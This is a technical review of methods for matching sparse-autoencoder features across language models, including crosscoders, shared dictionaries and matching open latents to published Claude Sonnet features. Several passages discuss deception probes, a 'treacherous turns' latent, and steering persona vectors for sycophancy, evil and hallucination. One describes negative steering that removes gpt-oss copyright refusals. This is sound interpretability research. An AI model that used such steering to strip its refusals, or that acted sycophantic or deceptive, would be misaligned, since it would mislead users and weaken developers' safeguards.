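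Low similarities like these don't rule out good matches. The Arabic latents that Bricken and colleagues compared had a logit-weight correlation of just 0.23, despite firing on nearly the same tokens. The method also skips the layers between the SAE and the output, so it is least reliable for latents early in the model. The average similarity across all pairs, which was close to zero, is too low a baseline for a best match out of 50.

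Zhou and colleagues found best matches of only about 0.08 between MDLM and SEDD, two models with the same architecture and training text but different training objectives. One of the paper's main conclusions, that the objective shapes features more than the architecture does, draws on this result. For this pair, though, they compared the decoder directions directly, without going through the vocabulary. Separately trained models can use different coordinates, so this test could miss shared features. Chance would also produce matches of about 0.08, because the best match among 50 random directions in 768 dimensions has an average similarity of about 2.25/√768.

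### Shared text as a rival explanation

Most of the models in these comparisons were trained on similar text. The Pythia and Mamba models were both trained on The Pile, and Chen and colleagues deliberately chose models with the same training data. Two dictionaries may therefore match because their models were trained on similar text rather than because language models in general tend to learn the same features.

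Text can have this effect through the models. The "pone" latents exist because journal citations are common in The Pile, and a model trained on few such citations would probably not have one. The text used to train the SAEs can also have an effect. *Dataset sensitivity in feature matching*, a post on the Alignment Forum, found that changing an SAE's training data altered its latents more than changing the seed did. Lan and colleagues compared two SAEs for Pythia 70M, one trained on The Pile and the other on RedPajama, another large text collection. The SAEs were similar in some layers but had almost no similarity in others, although the RedPajama SAE was also trained on about 80 times less text.

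As a control, Lan and colleagues trained an SAE on a version of Pythia 70M with random weights and compared it with an SAE for the normal model, using the same text for both. If the SAEs' training text were enough to produce a match, these two should have matched well. Only about 1% of pairs survived the filters, and the similarity scores were very low. This is only weak evidence against an explanation based on the SAEs' text alone, because few pairs survived even between normal models when the SAEs were trained on so little data. The control also can't test the effect of the models' own training text, because a random model hasn't learned from any. A better test would train two models on different collections of text and then train both SAEs on a third.

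Shared text is only partly a problem for predictions about closed models. Claude and GPT models also learn from large amounts of web text, so features from that text may well recur in them. But developers shape a chat model's persona and refusals in later training, partly with their own data. Good matches for months or countries are therefore weak evidence about whether features from that later training recur.

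### Safety-relevant families

None of these studies was designed to match latents for deception, sycophancy or personas. Some work from 2026 compares safety-related representations in several open models, but it uses other methods.

*Less is Enough* (2026) counted the active toxicity-related features in three chat models. Mistral 7B had the most, Qwen2 7B had the fewest for explicitly toxic text, and Llama 3.1 8B was in between. The paper attributes this order to differences in safety training, but the counts alone can't establish that because they also depend on how each dictionary was built. Two models with equal counts could also have different features.

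*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) studied features for harmful and harmless content in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and measured how much human languages shared them within each model. In all three, languages shared almost none of these features in the early layers and more in the middle ones. The safety signals were strongest in late layers, where English had the least overlap with other languages. The three models show a similar pattern, but the paper did not match individual latents across models. Comparisons in the middle layers, where Lan and colleagues found the highest similarity, may therefore miss many safety features.

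*Rift* (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, instead of an SAE. A deception probe built on Qwen also detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2. Prompt length could have explained some of this result. After controlling for it, *Rift* describes the finding as robust in two of the three families and unresolved for Phi-3. The transfer suggests that these models represent deception in related ways, but the probe's direction could correspond to one dictionary latent, several, or none.

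## Dictionaries trained jointly on several models

Researchers can avoid the disagreement between separately trained SAEs by training one dictionary on several models at once, so that each latent has a counterpart in every model from the start. But this training also encourages the latents to correspond, which makes it harder to tell how much the models themselves have in common.

### How crosscoders work

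The crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for the activations of two or more models or layers. Each latent has a single activation on each token but a separate decoder direction for each model. For models A and B, the version that Jiralerspong and Bricken used in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* is, leaving out the offsets and a term that revives dead latents:

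z = BatchTopK((E_A x_A + E_B x_B) / 2)

x̂_A = D_A z and x̂_B = D_B z

L = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖²

Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so the two activation vectors can have different numbers of dimensions. BatchTopK applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others as long as the average is k. Other crosscoders enforce sparsity with a penalty instead. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compares checkpoints from a model's pretraining, describes a version that sums the penalty over all the checkpoints.

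To see whether a latent belongs to both models or mainly to one, researchers compare the lengths of its two decoder directions. The relative decoder norm is

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A value of 0.5 means that the latent contributes equally to both models' reconstructions, 1 means that it contributes only to model A's, and 0 means that it contributes only to model B's. The measure does not capture what the directions do, so a latent with a value of 0.5 could still affect the two models differently.

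The loss favors shared latents because only a limited number can be active at once. Suppose one latent would reduce the squared error by 3 in each model, while another would reduce it by 5 in model A and not at all in model B. The shared latent lowers the total by 6 and the exclusive one by 5, so training favors the shared latent even though the exclusive one reduces model A's error more. In a standard crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, even the 500 most Llama-specific latents had an average relative norm of 0.89, where 1 would mean a latent was exclusive to Llama.

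Decoder norms can also make latents look more exclusive than they are. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, warns that this happens when training splits one shared mechanism across several latents or suppresses a shared direction on one side. The study estimates how many exclusive latents appear without a real difference by training a "null" crosscoder with the same dictionary size and training procedure. It accepts the real crosscoder's result only if that crosscoder has at least twice as many exclusive latents as the null one.

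### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken tried to correct the bias toward shared latents with a dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC), which divides the dictionary into a shared section and one exclusive section for each model. A latent in model A's section is computed only from model A's activations, and its decoder direction for model B is fixed at zero. It is therefore no longer at a disadvantage for not helping to reconstruct model B's activations.

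They first tested the design on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, with about 2.5% exclusive to model A and another 2.5% to model B. They applied a random affine transformation to model B's concept vectors to imitate a difference in architecture. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, but it also usually produced more false positives. In every design they tried, exclusive concepts appeared later in training than shared ones, as expected from the bias in the loss.

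In the artificial test, a single affine map relates all the shared concepts. This makes it easier in this respect than the real problem, where linear maps between models from different families lose much of the variance.

Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared two pairs of open chat models. The first was Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and the second was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger R1 model. For each pair, they trained a DFC with 131,072 latents, reserving 5% for each model. The training data was 100 million aligned positions, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. For Llama and Qwen, the DFC explained 81.7% of the variance, the same as a standard crosscoder.

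They had Claude Opus 4.1 flag exclusive latents whose labels suggested harmful content or other concerns, then steered the models with the most promising of those latents.

| Model | Exclusive feature | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) | Positive steering gives propaganda-like answers; negative steering gives more truthful ones |
| Llama 3.1 8B | American exceptionalism | Positive steering gives claims of American superiority; negative steering has no clear effect |
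| gpt-oss-20b | Copyright refusal | Positive steering gives a refusal, on copyright grounds, to explain a peanut butter and jelly sandwich; negative steering removes real copyright refusals |
| gpt-oss-20b | ChatGPT identity | Positive steering makes the model identify itself as ChatGPT |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | CCP alignment | Similar to Qwen3-8B |

When the copyright refusals were removed, the model usually made up the passage it was asked for instead of reproducing it accurately. Earlier work had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political features, but they had not known about the copyright mechanism, so the copyright mechanism is the better example of how a crosscoder can reveal an unexpected difference.

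The CCP feature appears in both comparisons, but this is weak evidence of recurrence across developers, since the DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3-8B.

Some of the features also depended on the seed. In three runs on Llama and Qwen, the CCP feature appeared every time, while separate features for American exceptionalism, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending each appeared in two. The CCP feature's label varied too, describing Chinese human rights issues and the persecution of dissidents in one run and authoritarian governments more generally in another.

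### What "exclusive" means

To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a stitching map between Llama and Qwen. They steered one model with a latent's own decoder direction and the other with the mapped version, using open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude then rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a score of 5 means the effect did not transfer at all.

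The DFC's exclusive latents received a score of 5 more often than the most exclusive latents in a standard crosscoder. All the political features in the Llama and Qwen comparison scored 5. In a separate test with 30 prompts, the CCP direction had almost no effect in Llama, and the American exceptionalism direction left Qwen at the lowest possible rating.

A high score can also mean that the stitching map failed. One Llama latent made the model write about floating islands, but its mapped version made Qwen repeat phrases such as "the user is the user". Claude rated the effects as completely different, which gives an exclusivity score of 5. Qwen surely represents islands in some way, so the score is better evidence of a poor mapping than of a concept missing from Qwen. A random sample of other latents with the maximum score included ones for hiking trails and winter weather in Llama, and for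 leap years and the Django programming framework in Qwen.

Many of the flagged latents covered the same subjects in both exclusive sections, including hacking, violence, sexual content and medical misinformation. Seven latents in each section concerned psychological manipulation. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider these likely false positives, though they also suggest that the models may produce similar safety behavior through different mechanisms. Judging by the labels, both models have a family of manipulation latents, even though the crosscoder classed each latent as exclusive to one model.

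The design makes this kind of error likely. Each exclusive section has about 6,550 latents, whether or not the models differ in that many ways, and training uses them to reduce the reconstruction error. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) tests a possible remedy, a penalty on exclusive latents that favors shared ones unless an exclusive latent reduces the error enough to outweigh the penalty.

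Jiralerspong and Bricken claim that Qwen has a direction for CCP alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. This claim is narrower than the word "exclusive" suggests, since it leaves open whether Llama has the concept. A missing counterpart in a DFC therefore doesn't by itself show that a feature fails to recur.

### Moving personas from Llama to Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken also used the shared section to transfer persona vectors from Llama to Qwen. A persona vector is a direction in activation space that pushes a model toward a character trait. They found vectors for sycophancy, evil and hallucination in Llama without using an SAE or a crosscoder, so the dictionary had not learned them as single features.

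To translate a vector v_A, they selected the ten shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it. They then averaged the same latents' Qwen directions, weighting each by its similarity:

v_B = Σ wᵢ dᵢ_B / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = cos(dᵢ_A, v_A)

Finally, they rescaled the result to the length of the original vector and used it to steer Qwen.

The sycophancy vector made both models flatter the user and agree excessively, and the hallucination vector made both invent Nobel Prize winners. The evil vector's effect varied more between the models, making Llama's replies dark and nihilistic and Qwen's manipulative and predatory. These results suggest that the crosscoder's paired directions can transfer a complex behavior between model families.

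These results do not show that either model has a single latent for sycophancy. The most similar latent had a cosine similarity of 0.38 to the sycophancy vector, and its label described first-person pronouns and emotional language from narcissistic personalities. Others in the top ten had labels for sarcasm, informal blog writing, formal business letters and marketing. For the hallucination vector, the highest similarity was 0.26, and several of the labels described formal or corporate writing. The evil vector had more obvious components, including latents for sadistic behavior and manipulation.

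The evidence for the transfer is a set of sample replies, which can't show how reliably it works. A stronger test would be to compare the direction and effect of the translated vector with those of a sycophancy vector found independently in Qwen. Translating random combinations of shared latents would also help check whether the behavior depends on the ones selected.

### One dictionary for four models

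Ognev and colleagues designed SharedSAE to be a dictionary that researchers can label once and then use on any one of several models. They trained it on four base models of roughly one billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, with 128 active at a time, and a separate encoder and decoder for each model.

During half of the training steps, all four models jointly select the latents:

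I = TopK(Σ a_m / ‖a_m‖)

Here a_m is the vector of latent activations from model m's encoder, before selection. Dividing it by its norm gives the models similar influence. An earlier version omitted this division, and Gemma accounted for 93% of the total because its activations are much larger. In the other half of the training steps, the activations of one randomly chosen model determine the latents selected for all four. This trains each encoder to work without the others.

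The loss sums the error in reconstructing each model's activations from its own latent activations and the error in reconstructing them from each of the other models' latent activations, after rescaling. The second term rewards latents that carry the same information in every model.

When one model selects latents alone, SharedSAE explains an average of 80.3% of the variance. Dedicated SAEs, trained separately for each model, explain 83.1%, so the shared dictionary explains 96.6% as much. The table compares SharedSAE with other joint methods. In USAE, one randomly chosen model encodes each batch and all the models decode it. SPARC adds up the models' latent activations and selects the same latents for every model. Researchers first used both methods on vision or multimodal models.

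| Dictionary | Variance explained, one model selecting | Median correlation, joint selection | Median correlation, each model selecting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAEs, matched post hoc | 83.1% | Not applicable | 0.43 |
| SharedSAE | 80.3% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| USAE | 76.0% | Not applicable | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 61.3% | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Crosscoder | 57.4% | Not given | Not given |

The correlations for USAE and SPARC come from shorter training runs than their variance figures. SharedSAE's correlation is about 1.8 times that of the matched dedicated SAEs and slightly higher than the 0.77 for two SAEs trained on one Qwen model. Two different models are unlikely to resemble each other more than one model resembles itself, so at least some of the agreement must come from the joint training.

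### One SAE behind a set of adapters

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, convert the models' activations to a common form before training an SAE. Each model has two linear adapters, one to map its activations toward a shared 3,072-dimensional space and one to map them back. Small networks shared by all the models complete both mappings. Training rewards placing different models' activations for the same text close together, and reconstructing each model's activations from the other models' vectors in the shared space.

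They then froze this system and trained one SAE on the shared vectors of four models, from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families. For each pair of models, they divided the number of latents active in both by the number active in either, a ratio called the Jaccard overlap. The average was between 0.59 and 0.61 for every pair, compared with about 0.001 by chance. Since 32 latents are active in each model, an overlap of 0.6 means about 24 of them are the same.

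Kim and colleagues trained the shared space and the SAE without OLMo 2 7B, then fitted adapters for it on 100,000 text positions. Its overlap with the other models was also between 0.60 and 0.61. But they trained its adapter to match the average of the other models' shared vectors, and similar vectors activate similar latents in any SAE. The overlap therefore mainly shows that a linear adapter can predict what the other models represent.

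Kim and colleagues also selected the models for compatibility. They fitted a linear map between each candidate and Llama 3.2 3B, then tested whether they could use the mapped activation to identify the matching text among 4,096 options. This worked at least 98.6% of the time for four candidates in their published screen and less than 5% of the time for five, which they excluded. These five included Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma 3 4B. The overlap of 0.6 therefore describes models that were already easy to align. But failing the screen doesn't prove that a model has no shared features, since Ognev and colleagues included a smaller Gemma 3 model by a different method.

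The common SAE also loses more information than dedicated SAEs. Replacing a model's activations with the common SAE's reconstruction increased the model's prediction loss two to six times as much as a dedicated SAE's reconstruction did. Kim and colleagues report that the common SAE keeps 94% to 99% of the dedicated SAEs' usefulness, but their baseline is deleting the activations, a baseline Gao and colleagues distrust.

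Their evidence on sycophancy comes from a single probe in the shared space rather than from the SAE. The probe separated sycophancy examples from controls perfectly in all five models. The positive examples came from a test that asks a model "are you sure?", while the controls came from a different part of the same test collection. The probe could therefore have learned a difference in format.

### Agreement that comes from training

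If several models must use the same latents on the same token, those latents will fire together whether or not the models represent the text in similar ways, so the resulting correlation can be misleading. SPARC had the highest correlation under joint selection, but its median correlation fell to zero when each model selected its own latents. The four models still shared an average of 49 of their 128 selected latents per token. Most of this agreement involved a core of about 7,600 frequently used latents, while the rest of the dictionary showed little correlation between models.

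SharedSAE does much better when each model selects alone. The four models have an average of 59 selected latents in common, compared with about 3 by chance. For a typical latent, two models share about 31 of the 50 tokens that activate it most strongly, compared with about 13 for matched dedicated SAEs. Joint selection during testing therefore can't fully explain the similarity. These results still include the effect of training, which involved selecting alone and used a loss that rewarded similar activations. When Ognev and colleagues removed the cross-model term from an earlier version, the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

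To test the dictionary on a model it had not been trained on, they trained SharedSAE on three of the four models, froze the dictionary, and trained only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. Models added this way had a median correlation of 0.785 with the others, and SharedSAE explained about 98% as much of their variance as dedicated SAEs did. The method also worked for the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B, Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B, and a Qwen3.5 model that uses a different form of attention in most of its layers.

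These results show that the dictionary is useful beyond the models that shaped it. But the new encoder learns from latents selected using the original models, so its agreement with them also comes partly from training. If researchers trained a separate probe on each of four models to detect words that start with S, the probes would agree because they had the same target. Their agreement would show that each model's activations contain this information, but not that an SAE trained on each model alone would have a latent for it.

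#### Labels and effects

Training does not use labels, so comparing them offers another check on whether a latent represents the same concept in each model. Ognev and colleagues labeled 90 latents separately for each of the four models, using that model's strongest activating examples. In 88 cases, all four labels described the same concept. However, the researchers had chosen most of the candidates because their activations were highly correlated across models. Latents that fire on the same text will usually get the same label, so agreement on labels is not independent of the training.

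Labels transferred less well in a broader sample of 100 latents. Shared labels that were clear in at least one model accounted for only 17% of the label and model combinations. Their average clarity score across all four models was 0.85 out of 1, but their score for whether steering produced the described concept was only 0.21. Dedicated SAEs also had low steering scores, so the problem is not limited to shared dictionaries.

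The effects of latents are a better test because the loss does not directly reward them. Ognev and colleagues added the same latent's direction to each model and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between models was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. When they steered all four models with 12 labeled latents at twice the usual strong activation, the target concept appeared in an additional 30% to 42% of continuations, while random latents had almost no effect. However, the text became less coherent, and latents that detected particular words never produced them. Shared latents can therefore have related effects in different models, but they are far from interchangeable.

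Ognev and colleagues also repeated their measurements on Wikipedia after training the dictionary on educational web pages. The median correlation was 0.72, and they conclude that the sharing is a property of the models, not of the dictionary's training text. The result shows that the latents work on new text. However, all four models probably learned from Wikipedia, so the sharing could come from similar pretraining data instead of similarities between the models themselves.

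#### Remaining doubts

A model with random weights would be a useful control. If researchers could attach it to the frozen dictionary and get nearly the same correlations, much of the agreement would have to come from the input text and the training of the encoder. Researchers could also train several shared dictionaries with different seeds. Ognev and colleagues found that the variance explained hardly changed between three seeds, but dictionaries with different latents could have the same score.

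The number of exclusive features also depends heavily on the design. The DFC reserved 10% of its latents for features of one model or the other. In SharedSAE, Ognev and colleagues looked for latents that only one model used and at first found 1,397. With more text, most turned out to be shared or too rare to classify. After further checks, they found only 24 that responded in a single model, or 0.07% of the dictionary. The two studies used different models, and neither percentage is a direct estimate of how many features are exclusive.

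The results also provide little evidence about the feature families that matter most for safety. Ognev and colleagues used matched pairs of texts to search SharedSAE for 13 kinds of concept from earlier SAE research, and rejected most of the candidates. The six latents they kept respond to praise, negative feeling, uncertainty, hypothetical statements, programming operations and commands. None is specific to deception, sycophancy or a persona. The latent for negative feeling came partly from a search for moral wrongdoing, but it responds to words such as "terrible" and "harsh". Small base models trained without chat data may also be a poor place to look for personas.

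All of these methods need activations from every model on the same text, so outsiders can't apply them to Claude or to OpenAI's closed GPT models. Attaching a closed model to a frozen open dictionary would also require the closed model's activations, but Anthropic or OpenAI could do this internally and report which latents still matched, without releasing any weights. A feature found in gpt-oss-20b, such as the one for copyright refusal, is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's closed models.

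## Matching features when one model's dictionary is closed

Outsiders looking for feature counterparts in Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4 have to compare open dictionaries with whatever Anthropic and OpenAI have published. That material can support a match for an individual feature, but not an estimate of how much of a closed dictionary recurs.

### What outsiders have and lack

For Sonnet, outsiders have activating examples, short labels, transcripts of steered conversations and descriptions of how researchers found particular latents. One appendix lists about 90 safety-relevant latents with labels, most of which Claude wrote. Templeton and colleagues took the examples from The Pile, excluding one collection of books, and from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. An outsider can therefore search for the original document when a snippet breaks off mid-sentence. None of this text has the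 chat format Sonnet normally uses, so the examples may poorly represent latents that matter mainly in conversation.

Each latent's page shows its strongest examples, along with random examples from evenly spaced bands between zero and the maximum activation. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* recommends adding the share of activations in each band, which the pages don't give. Without it, a reader can see that the bridge latent fires weakly on other monuments, but not how often.

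Outsiders lack the encoder, the decoder, activations on text of their choice and nearly all of the latents, so they cannot compute decoder similarity, co-activation or causal similarity.

The published material also has little evidence about which inputs a latent does not fire on. In one of the few exceptions, Sonnet's latent for code errors fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English walking directions. Negative results like this are especially useful because an outsider can repeat the test on an open latent.

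### Four grades of evidence

#### Label match

To look for a label match, a researcher searches an open dictionary's labels for ones similar to a closed latent's published description. A person or a language model then judges whether each candidate pair matches. The batch also includes random pairs, to measure how often the judge approves unrelated labels.

A match shows that both dictionaries have a latent that someone described in similar words. This is enough for a shortlist, but a latent's description can vary even within one paper. Templeton and colleagues call one Sonnet latent "treacherous turns", an AI safety term for an AI that cooperates until it is strong enough to act on its real goals. Their appendix describes the same latent as representing people who expose their true goals after a triggering event. The published examples for this latent include a company takeover and an online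 platform that adds advertising once it dominates its market.

One description can also fit several latents. The largest Sonnet dictionary has at least six whose labels mention biological weapons, so a latent from an open model with that label has no obvious single counterpart. Other labels are misleading. A GPT-2 latent on Neuronpedia has a label about the "golden gate", but its strongest examples are about a golden spiral, a golden age and a golden ticket.

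#### Example match

To match latents by example, a researcher runs the closed latent's published examples through an open model and looks for latents that fire on them. A match shows that the open latent responds to those examples, whatever its label.

Two latents could share all their strongest examples and still differ on most of the text that activates them. The clearest published examples come from the strongest activations, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that many random activations of their latents, especially in GPT-4, do not fit a single meaning.

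#### Causal match

A causal match requires steering a latent in the open model and comparing the result with a published account of steering its counterpart in the closed model. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a version of Sonnet, available to the public for 24 hours in 2024, with the Golden Gate Bridge latent turned up. It recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when users asked how to spend $10, and when they asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

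A researcher could give an open model the same prompts while steering the candidate latent, then repeat this with random latents and latents for related concepts. A judge who didn't know which latent produced which reply would compare the candidate's replies with the others.

The published method is detailed enough to repeat. Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, changed one latent's activation in the reconstruction, and left the error unchanged. They did this at every token, typically with values between −10 and 10 times the latent's maximum activation. At extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, Sonnet typically produced nonsense, for example repeating one token indefinitely. The maximum depends on the dictionary and the text, so ten times the maximum in one model has no exact equivalent in another, and the researcher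 should try a range of strengths.

A match at this grade shows that a direction in the open model has an effect like that of Sonnet's latent. It is weaker evidence that the two latents are the same, because different latents can have overlapping effects. For example, setting Sonnet's latent for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum also made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have.

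A steering direction can be found without a dictionary. In two of seven cases, Templeton and colleagues steered Sonnet about as well using the difference between its average activations on a few contrasting prompts as they did using dictionary features. The published transcripts are also mostly single examples, so they give no success rate to compare with an open model's.

#### Recipe match

In a recipe match, the researcher repeats the search that found a closed feature, this time on an open model, and checks whether it finds the same kind of feature. Replications of OpenAI's persona findings are recipe matches.

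In one search, Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet four questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?" They listed the latents that fired most strongly across the four, leaving out any that also fired on a question about the weather. The list included latents for insincere replies such as "I'm fine", for ghosts and souls, and for AI that becomes self-aware. A researcher could ask an open chat model the same five questions and apply the same filter.

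A recipe match requires no access to the closed latent, and it can show that a feature plays a similar role in both models. But the recipe will return a list of top-ranked latents for any model, whether or not they match. Some may rank highly because of the prompts' wording, since a question about feelings will activate latents for feelings. The researcher should therefore run the recipe on unrelated questions too, and have someone compare the lists with Sonnet's without knowing which questions produced each list.

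An outsider's strongest case would combine several grades of evidence. If a recipe and an example search independently led to the same open latent, and steering it then had the published effect, the match would be much less likely to be a coincidence than if only one of these results held.

### An example match for the Golden Gate Bridge

The bridge latent is a good test case because its concept is unambiguous and Anthropic published a lot about it. Suppose a researcher wants to find its counterpart in a Llama Scope dictionary of 131,072 latents, for a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. One possible protocol is:

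1. Take the 20 published passages that most strongly activate Sonnet's latent, and cut each to the same length around the highlighted tokens.
2. Run these snippets through Llama and its SAE, and record which latents fire on each one. Ignore the first token, where some latents fire regardless of the text.
3. Run several thousand random snippets of the same length, from the same text collections, to measure how often each latent fires anyway.
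4. Rank the latents by how many of the 20 snippets they fire on, corrected for these background rates.
5. Test the leading latents on fresh text about the bridge.
6. Test them on near misses, which resemble the original snippets but concern something else.

The researcher should set the passing scores for the last two steps in advance, because almost any latent can look like a match to someone hoping for one.

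#### How many false matches to expect

Suppose that an unrelated latent fires on any given snippet with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of firing on at least 10 of the 20 snippets is

P = Σ C(20, i) pⁱ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 10 to 20

where C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose i snippets from 20. With p = 0.05, this is about 1 in 90 million. Even across 131,072 latents, the expected number of false matches is only about 0.0015.

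That result depends on each latent firing rarely. If 1% of them, or about 1,311, fire on half of all snippets, each has a 59% chance of reaching 10 hits. These latents alone would produce about 770 false matches.

Both rates are illustrative, but a latent's firing rate per token gives a rough idea of what to expect. If it fires on a share q of tokens, independently, its chance of firing somewhere in a snippet of n tokens is

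p = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The snippets printed in the Sonnet paper are about 100 characters long, or very roughly 25 tokens. If firings were independent across tokens, a latent that fires on about 0.2% of tokens would fire on 5% of these snippets, and one that fires on about 2.7% of tokens would fire on half of them. Real firings tend to cluster, which lowers the share of snippets a latent fires on at a given per-token rate.

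Some latents fire far more often than that. Gao and colleagues found that the densest latents in GPT-2 were active on 20% to 40% of tokens. The top two mainly tracked a token's position in the text, and another responded to repetitive sequences. A latent that fires independently on 20% of tokens would fire at least once in 99.6% of 25-token snippets, so it would usually score 20 out of 20 whatever the snippets were about.

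Firing rates also vary by orders of magnitude, so no single firing rate p suits a whole dictionary. The researcher needs to measure p for each latent, calculate the probability that the latent would get at least as many hits by chance, and multiply by the number of latents tested. For a latent with p = 0.05 and 10 hits, the result is 0.0015. For one with p = 0.5 and all 20 hits, it is 0.125. Ranking by raw hits would put the second latent first, although its score is much weaker evidence.

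The number of false matches also depends on the number of snippets, and the paper prints only five for the bridge latent. A latent with p = 0.05 fires on all five about once in 3.2 million tries, which gives 0.04 false matches across the dictionary. That may be acceptable for one search, but searches for 100 Sonnet latents would produce about four false matches in total. If 1% of latents fired on half of all snippets, they would add about 41 false matches to every search.

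#### Fresh text and near misses

The calculation helps only with unrelated latents. All five printed snippets contain the words "Golden Gate Bridge", so a latent for part of that phrase would fire on all of them. Sonnet has several such latents. Templeton and colleagues listed the five latents that fired most strongly on "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". Only the first was the bridge latent, and the other four account for most of the near misses in this table.

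| Near miss | Latent it would expose |
|---|---|
| An unnamed bridge, in several languages | The word "bridge" |
| Golden Gate Park | Phrases containing "Golden Gate" |
| The Brooklyn Bridge | "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges |
| Times Square or Machu Picchu | Names of landmarks |
| Alcatraz | Places in San Francisco |
| A golden age or a golden ticket | The word "golden" |

The last row matters because such latents are easy to find in open dictionaries. Neuronpedia has one for layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B, labeled "references to the word 'Golden' and related terms associated with it".

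To count as a true counterpart, the open latent should fire much more strongly on the bridge than on anything else in the table. Requiring it not to fire on any of the near misses would be too strict, because Sonnet's own bridge latent fires weakly on similar bridges and other monuments and would fail that test.

The fresh text should include descriptions that never name the Golden Gate Bridge, such as "the orange suspension bridge at the entrance to San Francisco Bay", and the Wikipedia sentences that Templeton and colleagues tried in six other languages, including Korean, Russian and Greek. Sonnet's bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in each of these languages. A latent from the open model that did the same would be a convincing match. Failure would be harder to interpret, since a small model may be worse than Sonnet at Greek.

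The search could also fail because the dictionary is too small. In Sonnet, a dictionary had about an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency in the training data was slightly below 1 divided by the number of working latents. If the same rule holds for Llama, a dictionary of 131,072 latents probably has dedicated latents only for concepts that occur at least about once every 131,000 tokens. Most text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge far less often than that.

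The best match for the Golden Gate Bridge feature in the Llama dictionary might be a broader latent, like the one in the smallest Sonnet dictionary that also fires on the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. This would show that the Llama dictionary lacks a separate latent for the bridge, but not that Llama has no representation of it. A Gemma Scope 2 dictionary with a million latents would be a better place to look, though even that may be too small.

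### The selection problem

Anthropic and OpenAI chose which latents to publish, and Templeton and colleagues found many of the safety-relevant ones with targeted prompts. A feature absent from Anthropic's feature browser could be missing from the model, from the dictionary, or only from the browser.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compares the safety-relevant latents that Anthropic listed from its smallest Sonnet dictionary with those from its largest. Only 7 of the 22 from the smallest seemed to have a counterpart on the other list, which the essay presents as evidence that SAEs don't find a consistent set of features. A commenter objected that the lists aren't exhaustive. The commenter was 80% confident that the largest dictionary had counterparts for at least some of the other 15, but pointed out that no one could check without Anthropic's help.

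Both dictionaries describe the same layer of Sonnet. If selection makes agreement this hard to measure there, a similar count between Sonnet and an open model would be even less informative.

The GPT-4 viewer has a related problem. Its button for opening a random latent lets visitors look beyond what interests them, but OpenAI does not explain in the viewer's notice how it chose the 65,536 latents it made available. Even if it chose them at random, a family of 100 latents would have a 67% chance of having no member in the viewer.

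Selection also distorts the match rate among the latents that did appear. Let r be the true share of closed latents that recur in an open model, and suppose that the developer is a times as likely to publish a recurring latent as a non-recurring one. The expected match rate among published latents is then

r_published = ra / (ra + 1 − r)

If 20% of a model's latents recur in other models, and recurring latents are 10 times as likely to be published as the rest, then 71% of published latents will recur. It is plausible that recurring latents are much more likely to be published, because clear, widely recognized concepts are both more attractive to publish and more likely to appear in other models. Outsiders don't know how much more likely, so a high match rate among published latents is compatible with almost any true rate across the full dictionary.

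In one published result, Templeton and colleagues largely avoided this problem by starting from lists of concepts instead of latents. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the final token. Sonnet wrote explanations for these latents, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically indicated the concept. They measured coverage of the London boroughs this way. They also studied chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category.

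An outsider could run the same test on an open dictionary and compare the coverage rates. This recipe match would give a meaningful percentage, but only for concepts that people can list. There is no agreed list of kinds of deception, for example, to check against.

### Reading a closed model's text through an open SAE

Anyone can run a closed model's replies through an open model and its SAE, which may seem to get around the lack of access. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this with large collections of text, describing each document by its SAE latent activations. Comparing replies this way showed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous requests more often than nine other frontier models did. The paper also traces how the behavior of OpenAI's models changed over time.

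These findings are about text, because the closed model affects the result only through the words it wrote. The open model processes the reply, and its SAE breaks the resulting activations into latents. The same reply would produce the same latents if a person or a model with entirely different internals had written it. A deliberate lie and an honest mistake can be the same sentence, so a deception latent in the open model's SAE can't distinguish them unless something else in the text reveals the lie.

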